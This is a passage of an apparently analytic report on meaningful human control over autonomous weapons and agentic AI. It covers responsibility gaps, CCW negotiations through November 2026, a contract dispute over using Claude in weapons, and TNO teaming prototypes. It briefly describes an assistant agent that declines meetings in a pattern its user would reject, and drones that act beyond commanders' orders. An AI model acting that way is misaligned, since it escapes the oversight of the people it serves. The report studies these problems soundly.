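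In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how a person can exercise control in advance. Their example is a software agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. If she approved every message, the agent would be of little use, but checking overall patterns periodically would be too coarse. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then inspects its work over longer periods and revises these instructions. For example, she may find that the agent had a good reason for each meeting it declined, but that over a week it mostly turned away students who needed supervision, a pattern she would never have accepted and could not have seen from any single refusal.

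Baum and colleagues admit that people can end up writing instructions and scheduling inspections only for show. They also hold that users should postpone deploying a high-risk agent if nobody can make it open to this kind of oversight. Their method suits correspondence better than attacks, because the group leader can usually rearrange a meeting but a commander can't take back a strike.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

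In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that changes its behaviour through experience can remove this basis for responsibility by acting in ways they could not predict or control, even if everyone involved has been careful.

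Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. Its programmers can reply that they could not foresee every choice of a machine that chooses for itself. The officer in charge ordered the mission but not the bombing. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that waging war justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

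An organisation can appear to close this gap by adding a person who approves each strike. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the danger as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. If the software in the town picks out a school bus, the operator's approval of the strike will be on record, and an inquiry can blame the operator even though the fault probably lies elsewhere.

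Baum and colleagues try to avoid both problems by separating answerability from blame. People who delegate a task owe an explanation for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. Blame becomes appropriate only if they can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper, replies that they had an earlier opportunity, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm.

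This ensures that the victims have someone to question, but it doesn't settle who should pay compensation. It also wouldn't be enough for a criminal conviction, which usually requires knowledge and intention. In Sparrow's example, perhaps nobody could be convicted for the deaths of the surrendering soldiers, even though somebody would have to answer for them.

### When several people each supply part of an order

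Suppose three people prepare a mission over the town, this time with no operator to approve the strikes. An analyst enters a list of vehicle types, a planner draws the search area, and a commander sets the hours. The analyst thinks the area is an army base, the planner thinks the list contains only tanks, and the commander relies on both of them. But the list includes a truck model that the local hospital also uses, and the machine destroys a hospital truck.

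*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that the tracing account suits systems with many people because its conditions need to hold for only some of them. That helps if at least one person understands the whole system, but here nobody does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar failure, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Tracing fails because the people with the necessary understanding are not the ones who accept responsibility.

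The tracing condition may still be met, because it requires only that someone be "in a position to understand" the order. A commander who had the list and the map on the same desk, and time to compare them, was in that position and is responsible for not looking. An order with shared authorship can therefore satisfy the condition if someone can examine the complete order before the machine acts on it.

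Distributed delegation can remove that opportunity. When the scout drone left the road to check a route for the medic's robot, only the machines' planning combined the commander's order with the medic's, and neither person could have examined the combination. The designer who gave priority to the latest request understood the rule but knew nothing about the road or the casualty. An inquiry could trace the outcome to that designer only by stretching "understanding" to cover a situation the designer never considered.

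Better records alone would not solve this. With the backward links that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for, an investigator could work back from the hospital truck to all three people who prepared the mission, but would still not find anyone who knew the combined effect of their contributions.

Recent work acknowledges this difficulty but does not resolve it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) lists situations with several human subjects among the challenges for tracing. Baum and colleagues exclude cases with several delegators because their analysis of responsibility does not easily extend to such cases. They do reject the idea that one person's share of responsibility reduces everyone else's. A user and a provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm, and this could also be true of the analyst, the planner and the commander. But each of them could reply that the harm came from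 the combined orders and lay outside their own role. A unit could rule out that reply by making one person responsible for checking combined orders, though this person would face the same queue as any other arbiter.

The tracking condition is also difficult to apply, because the drone that left the road responded to the medic's reasons and not to the commander's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant, and do not specify whose they must be. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tried to resolve an ambiguity in the account. As Baum and colleagues report his argument, a system should track reasons that actually justify an action, not just whatever motivates its user. But such reasons may apply to everyone, in which case tracking them does not show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come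 with a role, as a duty of confidentiality comes with membership of an institution. A shared drone serves people in several roles at once, so its designers still have to decide whose reasons take priority.

### Critics of the concept

The most common complaint about "meaningful human control" is that the phrase is too vague to apply. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* supports a requirement of meaningful human control but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" without further refinement. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* observes that international consensus does not extend to what the requirement demands. The meaning of the phrase affects which weapons a ban would cover, because Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that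 would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

Roff and Moyes reply that "meaningful" mainly indicates work that policymakers still have to do. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), likewise reports that civil society and some states found the phrase useful for framing the discussion. Roff and Moyes add that demanding compliance with existing law is no more precise, since a term such as "attack" can stretch to cover whatever a new weapon does. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose argument Schraagen summarises, would use the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as a minimum for interpreting the phrase. She warns that too strict a reading could rule out precision-guided weapons and so lead to more civilian deaths.

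Researchers have also begun to measure control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' own reports with measures of their behaviour in partially automated cars. Such work counters the claim that the concept can't be applied at all. It can't settle which account of the concept is right, and states that endorse the phrase "meaningful human control" may still disagree about the operator in the town.

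Other critics want to replace the word "control". The US Department of Defense speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which suits a missile that nobody can recall after launch. Kerstin Vignard, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, prefers "control" as more precise and less passive. A person can judge a strike to be wrong and have no means of stopping it. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes framing control as command, which people would exercise through "advance control directives" drawn up before deployment.

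Bode prefers the term "agency", the capacity to make choices and act. In her view, the phrase "human in the loop" directs attention to the last moments before an attack and away from earlier stages such as preparing data. It also implies that people and machines are separate, although working with a machine changes how a person decides. Agency is then distributed between them, along a spectrum from more human to more machine. This describes the console well, since the software has already chosen what the operator sees. But a spectrum has no cut-off point, and a commander or a court needs to know when the human share is too small.

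Schraagen, a researcher at TNO, argues that control and autonomy are compatible because all machine autonomy is bounded. People determine what a weapon should do and within which constraints, which he calls "mission autonomy". The weapon has "platform autonomy" only within those constraints. On this view, a commander who sets limits in the evening can still be in control the next morning, and control belongs to everyone involved in design, testing and mission planning.

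The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that programming a weapon in advance does not put it under control later, when it selects one person and not another for reasons that may be unclear. Schraagen answers that a weapon that behaves in unintended ways was not tested properly, and that commanders would not trust it. This reply depends heavily on testing, and Schraagen himself stresses that real conditions differ from demonstrations. In one of his examples, a coalition commander must decide whether to use a system that another country developed and tested, perhaps in conditions unlike those of the battle. Bounded autonomy works best where the bounds are narrow and one group sets them all. With several delegators, the machine may stay within each person's limits and still do something none of them wanted.

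Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo question the idea that control means a person supervising a machine. Supervisors who mostly watch lose track of the situation, lose their skills and come to trust the machine too much. Organisations often respond with more automation, which makes the problem worse. Tsamados and colleagues would treat control as something people and machines produce together, with information and tasks passing between them as the situation changes. This is a more realistic aim for a team than constant supervision by one person, but it leaves open who is accountable when the collaboration fails.

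### More capable machines

Older targeting software could match a radar signal or the outline of a tank, but it could not respond to an unexpected reason to hold fire. A system built on a large AI model might apply an instruction such as "spare anyone who seems to be surrendering" in situations its designers never specified. It might also detect children in the picture more reliably than a person with five seconds to look. Removing the operator could then improve tracking, although Article 36 would see it as the end of human control.

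Some evidence calls for caution about how well such systems would recognise reasons on a battlefield, where they would have to pick out the morally relevant features from a mass of other detail. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which language models struggled to do this, although they did well on ethical problems that had been set out neatly for them.

Tracing may become harder even as tracking improves. An officer can learn in a training course what a torpedo will do, but large general-purpose models behave less predictably and are harder to interpret, according to Tsamados and colleagues. They also report that operators tend to lose more awareness of the situation as a system's range of abilities grows. Conversation gives users a new way to direct and question a model, but the model's answers may not reveal how it will act. Baum and colleagues note that a manager can ask a human subordinate,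 "Do you see why this matters?" and correct them if the answer is wrong, whereas talking to an AI agent is not guaranteed to change how it tends to behave.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that responds to reasons, but that nobody properly understands, to a person who has been manipulated or brainwashed. That person's behaviour responds to someone else's reasons. The wolf classifier shows the practical danger. If a machine spares a hospital truck and its user can't tell why, the user has little reason to expect it to spare the next one.

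## What states have agreed and refused in the weapons debate

A draft text that governments considered in July 2026 would have required autonomous weapons to be explainable, so that users could find out why a machine had, for example, spared a hospital truck. Governments left out that requirement when they adopted the text in September. The text came from an expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a sentence. The adopted text therefore shows how much control the most reluctant governments will accept, at least on paper.

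### "Control" and "judgment"

The CCW talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, a year after Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Campaigners and some governments took up the phrase, but the member states as a group did not. The eleven guiding principles they adopted in 2019 keep humans responsible for decisions about using weapons, but refer to "human-machine interaction" where campaigners wanted "control". By 2025 the negotiators were working with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

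The United States has its own formula. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its primer, the Congressional Research Service draws on a 2018 US government paper to explain that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within the weapon. Human judgment requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it by hand. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

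By this standard, a commander who sets limits in the evening may well have exercised enough judgment for the next morning. The operator who has five seconds to approve each strike in a town matters less, because whoever decided to use the system there can exercise the required judgment.

At the expert group's session in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations found this too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law. A person can exercise judgment, good faith and care without having a way to stop a weapon. Some delegations also objected that the existing law of war does not use the term "control". Pakistan answered that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet this century's challenges, whether or not the words are already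 in the law.

### The December 2025 draft

In 2023 the member states asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates called it the "rolling text".

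The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, deals with human control in its third part, Box III. Under paragraph 6, states need context-appropriate human judgement and control to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Paragraph 7 lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people give due regard to ethics.
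- Make sure that those responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
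- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Most of these are limits that people set before an attack, similar to those SIPRI and the ICRC described in 2020. None requires a person to approve each target. The second measure even assumes that a weapon will carry out several engagements on its own, which Article 36 would accept only within a single attack. "Context-appropriate" works much like "appropriate" in the US directive, because it lets the required amount of control vary from case to case.

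The word "should" weakens the list further. When the chair presented the draft to observers in January 2026, some complained that it recommended legal reviews, testing and training when it ought to require them. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that others disliked the word "significantly" in the third measure. A weapon could make many small changes to its mission, none of them significant alone, and end up doing something its commander never considered.

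### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

Observers also noticed in January that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. The July draft restored it and added explainability. Roughly, a weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it does so consistently. It is traceable if an investigator can reconstruct how it came to attack something, and explainable if a person can understand the reasons for what it did.

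The ICRC defended the four requirements in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), arguing that they help put into practice the law of war's existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. Mexico also welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability in the 2 September debate, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026).

Other delegations did not regard these as agreed terms in the law of war, or thought that states interpreted them differently. The chair acknowledged the objection on 3 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), but he kept the paragraph because it mattered to many states, and he tried to clarify the terms. Campaigners report in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)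 that the text the group adopted a day later contained none of the four terms and had lost its reference to ethics. They blame Russia and the United States for weakening it.

The objection is reasonable for "explainable", because engineers disagree about what counts as an explanation of a complex model's output. It is much less convincing for "predictable", because a commander who can't foresee a weapon's effects can't judge whether an attack would be lawful, even if the law doesn't use that word.

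A weaker requirement survived. States must ensure that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The chair had changed this from ensuring that people do understand, arguing that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. The new wording is close to the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which someone can meet by being in a position to understand. But the requirement mainly concerns what the weapon is likely to do, and a user could know that without learning why it did not attack a particular truck.

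### The report of September 2026

The group's report is officially dated Friday 4 September, although the chair had to "stop the clock" that evening and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday. Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a "combination" of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari analyses this wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

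Before the adoption, the chair stated his reading of the paragraph in a meeting that the United Nations transcribed. He said a system falls under the description because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished between people choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and people naming only a class of targets from which the system picks. In the second case, the weapon still falls under the description. On this reading, a machine that a commander has told in the evening to attack tanks is an autonomous weapon the next morning, however carefully the commander set the limits.

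The table compares the report with the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the weapon | "Functionally integrated combination" | "Combination" of parts "operating together" |
| Person who does not intervene | "A human operator" | "A human being operating the system" |
| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", in the words of the United States and Turkey |
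| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
| Making or acquiring weapons that have no lawful use | States "shall refrain" | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | No requirement | No requirement, although the July draft had one |

In a statement on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The word order in the third row, "control and human judgment", applies it only to "judgment", so a government could argue that some of the control may come from a machine. France and Italy still spoke of human control after the adoption, and may believe they agreed to it.

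Before states adopted the text without a vote, Turkey put on record its understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Italy likewise described human judgment and control as exercised "directly or indirectly".

The chair removed the whole paragraph on making and acquiring weapons to help reach consensus. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the paragraph for possible future negotiations.

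Governments assessed the result a week later in a debate automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. France thought the report was well structured but listed several subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and how to put accountability into practice.

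### The November conference

The member states met for the convention's Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject, had proposed negotiating a protocol, a treaty attached to the convention, by 2028. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), the timetable was fifteen negotiating days in each of the next two years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to move faster and proposed twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027.

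A clear majority backed negotiations early in the week, but the wording then grew weaker. By Thursday evening the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday it proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning it still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both terms and they were gone by half past three. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who openly favours a treaty, reconstructs this sequence from closed meetings.

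The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold complains that Russia and the United States can now veto any move towards such rules within the convention, but the consensus rule would have let them do so under a negotiating mandate too. The weaker mandate makes their position easier because they can take part for two years without accepting that a treaty is the goal.

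Most states wanted more than this, but the published counts measure different things. On 29 October, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling on the convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states abstained. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, reported 156 votes for the previous year's milder resolution. The word "instrument" again leaves the legal force open, so the 163 votes cannot all be counted as support for a treaty.

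A smaller count, 98 states, is a closer measure of support for a treaty. During the conference the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes these states as supporting, or being open to, negotiations on a binding instrument. A government that is open to negotiations has not yet accepted any particular limit on its weapons.

### The reasons on each side

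Russia considers the existing law of war sufficient and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to have advantages that could reduce harm. Its delegation calls human control important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Russia can accept the word "control", which the United States resists, because accepting it commits a government to very little if each government decides for itself what the word means.

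The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its delegation praised the September report for explaining why control and human judgment are necessary, and asked for more work on how existing rules apply to these weapons. It also wants governments to share information about their own practice, because both practice and the technology are changing quickly. India asked for more time to deliberate. It warned against stigmatising new technologies and pointed out that states face different security conditions.

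European governments differ. France wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It was willing to negotiate but sought a mandate that everyone could accept. The United Kingdom put more weight on preserving the consensus and keeping legal, military and technical experts involved. Switzerland wants a legally binding instrument and would combine it with political commitments if necessary. Austria, one of the seven states behind the faster timetable, fears that without common rules, many different national interpretations will undermine the law.

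States seeking a treaty also argue that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. South Africa added that, after more than a decade of deliberation, continuing in the same way would be hard to justify. Many of these states still prefer to stay within the convention because it includes the major military powers. They have to weigh a weak text that those powers accept against a stronger one that those powers might ignore.

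The ICRC accepts that some autonomous weapons may be lawful but asks for two limits. The first is a ban on those that target people, including any triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

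The second limit would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. This would help a commander who has to decide in advance, because these targets are the least likely to become protected before the attack. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target for a few hours but protected again by the time the weapon strikes.

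### A limit set by contract

During the diplomatic discussions about the word "control", Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, tried to impose its own limits on the US government. It prohibits customers from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. In early 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, pressed the company to change these terms, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that adequate means of oversight don't yet exist.

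The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a few hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Varella, whose organisation campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, covers events up to March 2026, when the US military was still using Claude but reportedly planned to phase it out.

Varella also quotes a reported clause in OpenAI's contract that bars the department from using the AI to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the wording is accurate, the department largely determines how far the limit reaches, because it writes its own policy. Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment rather than human control, and US diplomats were rejecting the term "human control" in Geneva within weeks of the agreement. The clause might therefore apply to very few weapons.

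Anthropic's limit was stricter, but a contract binds only those who sign it, and the department found another supplier the same day. Five academics whom Varella cites argue that companies can't be the last defence against unreasonable demands from governments. Their argument supports public rules, which would apply whichever company supplied the model.

### Several operators and one weapon

The drafts and the September report do not discuss distributed delegation as such, but some of their terms affect it. The new phrase in paragraph 25, "operating together", may bring whole networks of machines under the description. Sari's example is a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. Under earlier drafts, which required "functionally integrated" components, the station would not have been part of the weapon because the battery can fire without it.

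The new phrase may also cover a looser arrangement in which one machine finds a target, another confirms it and a third attacks, with the roles changing as circumstances change. Nobody could then list the parts of the weapon in advance. The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari's EJIL: Talk! post doubts this.

If Sari is right, a scout drone watching a road could become part of a weapon once an armed vehicle can use the drone's pictures to choose a target. Lawyers might then have to review the drone under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the rule on new weapons. Other sensors and software that influence the choice of target would also come under legal scrutiny. But lawyers review equipment before anyone uses it in battle, and the drone and vehicle might be linked only during a mission.

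The chair had also replaced "user" with "operator" in the December draft. "User" could easily include a commander who orders an attack, whereas "operator" suggests the person at the console. In a team that shares machines, it may be unclear who that person is. When the medic sends a ground robot to a casualty and the robot calls on the drone, the medic may or may not count as the drone's operator. If the medic does, the medic's order might count as human intervention, even though the medic doesn't know a drone is involved. If not, the drone may have no operator at that moment.

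The December draft relies on "a responsible chain of human command and control" for accountability. This suits a strict hierarchy. But if the medic and the commander serve in different countries' forces, the drone is the only link between their chains of command, and the draft has no rule for deciding which chain prevails.

A single chain isn't always enough either. The analyst, the planner and the commander whose combined order destroyed the hospital truck could all have belonged to the same chain. The draft recommends training, clear instructions and understandable interfaces, which would help each of them understand the weapon. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed these measures as a key part of meaningful human control. But the measures don't make anyone responsible for checking the combined effect of the separate orders.

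The practical limits in paragraph 7 also become ambiguous when operators share a weapon. If two operators each allow it three engagements, it might carry out six without exceeding either operator's limit. People must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, but one operator may want to switch it off to protect civilians while another depends on it to defend a convoy. The rule that responsibility can't pass to machines doesn't settle how to divide it among the operators.

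There is a case for leaving such matters open, because armed forces organise command in different ways and detailed rules could be out of date before they took effect. The expert group can return to shared systems in 2027 and 2028, and the United States has suggested subgroups for specific legal and technical questions. Governments don't have to wait for the group before they buy systems that show each operator what the others have asked the machines to do.

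## Prototypes that try to keep distributed teams under control

To show each operator what the others have asked the machines to do, a system needs terms that people and machines can share. DASH, a design that TNO researchers described in 2021, uses four: goals, tasks, constraints and resources. TNO has since built the design into a demonstrator for naval ships. Naval experts liked its plays but had trouble reading the machine's goals.

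### How DASH works

DASH shows people the current state of the work and lets them direct it. In the scout drone example, the commander's goal might be a safe road, the task is to watch the road until noon, "do not fly over the village" is a constraint, and the drone is a resource. Barnhoorn and colleagues found that these four concepts matched those their ship's planning software already used, so the screen could show the plan in much the same form as the software stored it.

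Three tools build on this vocabulary. Plays let a person delegate a complex task quickly. Interaction modules form a web of interface parts that let people see and change the work, starting with an abstract picture and moving down to the details. Interdependency graphs show which parts of the work depend on which others. In the drone example, such a graph would connect the medic's evacuation to the route check, and the route check to the drone.

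A full graph of a busy team would be hard to read under pressure, so Barnhoorn and colleagues highlight only the links of whatever the user points at. Pointing at a goal highlights the tasks that serve it and the resources those tasks use. A missing link can be just as informative, because it may show that the machine isn't accounting for a resource that a task needs.

### DASH and the unwatched road

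If the commander and the medic had both had such a screen on the morning the drone left the road, it could have exposed several of the failures, but it would have resolved few of them.

| Failure | What the screen could show | What would remain unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks need the same drone | The drone has links to both the road watch and the route check | Which task comes first |
| The commander thinks the drone is on the road | The road watch has lost its resource | Whether the commander looks in time |
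| The robot's request omits the medic's order to avoid a school | The school constraint has no link to the drone | Somebody has to notice a link that isn't there |
| The medic cancels the evacuation but the drone carries on | The route check no longer serves any goal | Who may recall the drone |
| A driver relies on the road watch without telling anyone | Nothing | The driver gets no warning |

All of this works only if the robot's request to the drone appears in the system. If the two machines arrange the route check over their own radio link, the commander's screen stays as wrong as before.

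The highlighted links can also mislead, because they don't show what kind of relationship they represent. For example, Barnhoorn and colleagues note that a constraint linked to a goal might be essential to it or might be getting in its way. A commander who sees the drone linked to both the road and the route could conclude that it is managing both tasks.

### Translating between people and machines

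Machines from different manufacturers use different terms for their work. TNO's Social Artificial Intelligence Layer (SAIL) is software that translates between these machines and the people on the team. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues used an early version to control a simulated swarm of surveillance drones (*Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming*). Haije, van der Waa and Veltman describe a version rebuilt from scratch around a central server (*Connecting AI and HMT innovations*, 2021).

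In one example, a person wants a vehicle to search a street "safely". The vehicle has no setting for safety, but it may have one for its distance from other vehicles, and SAIL can translate "safely" into a distance of at least one metre. Whoever writes the translation table therefore decides what the word means, perhaps long before the mission. If a soldier said "safely" because there were children in the street, the vehicle would still only keep its distance from other vehicles.

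SAIL's message rules come close to strong delegation, in which both sides agree to the task. A team member who receives a proposal must accept it, reject it or answer "not understood". If no answer arrives within a time limit, the server sends "not understood" on the silent member's behalf, so the member who made the proposal at least learns that something went wrong.

Several functions that a distributed team would need were still only planned in 2021. The server did not yet keep a history for tracing decisions to their origin, find the best available team member for a task, or restrict who may order what. Tracing may be difficult because soldiers with the same role and the same type of handheld device might share one connection. A record could then identify the patrol but not the soldier who gave the order. Haije and colleagues also acknowledge that depending on a central server for communication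 makes the team brittle.

### A ship that proposes plans

The Dutch navy expects more threats and shorter reaction times at sea, with fewer people on board. IMMENS, the Integrated Multi-Manager Environment for Naval Ships, is TNO's concept for a system to help these smaller crews make plans. Earlier play-based interfaces left people to work out the best plan for reaching a goal, whereas IMMENS develops a plan and proposes it to the command team, which makes the final decision.

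Each of the ship's systems is represented by a software agent called a manager. Every resource belongs to exactly one manager, and other managers must request it. For example, the manager for engaging targets needs tracking data from the radar manager. These negotiations could go on forever, so another agent, called the director, guides them and chooses which plans to propose. The design combines two of the fixes for the unwatched road, exclusive ownership and an arbiter, although the arbiter here is a program.

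The director chooses using a utility function, a formula that scores each possible situation by how well it serves the command team's aim. The calculation starts from sensor readings and other low-level data. For instance, crew injuries lower a score called "Safety of personnel". The software links that score to medical evacuation, so the director can request one from the managers. The managers draw up partial plans from stored recipes. One partial plan may take a resource that another needs, so the director scores the whole set together before proposing anything.

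The demonstrator covers a single scenario, in which a frigate is escorting a valuable ship, such as an oil tanker, through a narrow strait. A recent drone attack has wounded three of the frigate's crew, and a helicopter coming to evacuate them is a few minutes away. Then two fighter jets appear, six minutes from the ship.

IMMENS proposes a play called "FBA response". When the command team clicks on it, a simulation opens, marked in purple, that fits the play into the current plan and shows its expected effect on air defence. The team can change the play's settings or accept the suggested ones. If someone points at the evacuation, the screen highlights the helicopter, its position on the map and the goal of keeping personnel safe.

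### What the naval experts made of it

Three experienced members of the Dutch navy, from its operations and engineering departments, took part in one workshop. They first explained how they would handle the scenario today. After a walkthrough of the demonstrator, they discussed claims about what each function should achieve and agreed on a score for each claim. In a second workshop, human factors researchers compared the demonstrator with a list of elements that make up a team of people and machines.

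The participants found plays clear and valuable, and they liked being able to simulate one before starting it. They also welcomed a shared display of the plan. At present the command centre has no digital version, and the commander knows the whole plan while each crew member knows only part of it. But the participants doubted that plays would suit hunting submarines, where each side continually responds to the other, and they asked how control would pass to a person when no play fitted and that person had to improvise.

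The display of constraints was insufficient because it did not make clear whether the ship was meeting a constraint, what the values meant, or whether they could change. The highlighted links were clear and informative, but participants disagreed that the links gave insight into the system's reasoning.

Participants had the most serious difficulty with goals. They wanted to know each goal's priority and weight, and whether a score described the current situation or a predicted one. One asked how to compare a plan's large loss in anti-submarine warfare with a small gain in personnel safety.

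Which plan wins can depend on the weights. Suppose the director adds two weighted scores. Plan A lets the frigate manoeuvre freely against the jets, and scores 0.9 for air defence and 0.3 for safety of personnel. Plan B keeps a steady course until the helicopter has picked up the wounded, and scores 0.6 for air defence and 0.8 for safety. If air defence has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, plan A wins by 0.72 to 0.66, but if the weights are equal, plan B wins by 0.70 to 0.60. A commander who approves plan A without knowing the weights has accepted somebody else's judgement of how to weigh the safety of the wounded against air defence.

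It is also doubtful that anyone can write a good enough formula. One workshop ended with the "fundamental question" of whether a valid, complete and generic utility model is possible for the variety of future missions. Barnhoorn and colleagues call this the most pressing issue in the evaluation. They add that the command team probably needs to control the formula both before and during a mission, because goals change. A crew under attack would then have to adjust the weights and judge the resulting plans in the same few minutes.

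Workshops are good at finding such gaps, and the demonstrator shows that managers, director and interface can run together in one scenario. But the participants judged a walkthrough and did not have to fight off an attack. We therefore can't infer from their approval of plays whether a tired crew would notice a bad proposal with six minutes left, or whether the screen would still be readable with a real ship's full set of systems. The participants raised the readability concern about the display of resources.

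The evaluation also involved only one command team with one aim. IMMENS coordinates many machines, but it has not been tested with people who have different aims. The commander and the medic would need to agree on a common aim, or on weights for their separate aims, before a director could help them.

### Orders the system never hears

The system does not pick up spoken orders, partly because of how IMMENS uses DASH. The original DASH design can direct people as well as machines, but the IMMENS version delegates only to machines. Any large plan also depends on the ship's crew, which consists of several teams in different places, each with its own knowledge and resources.

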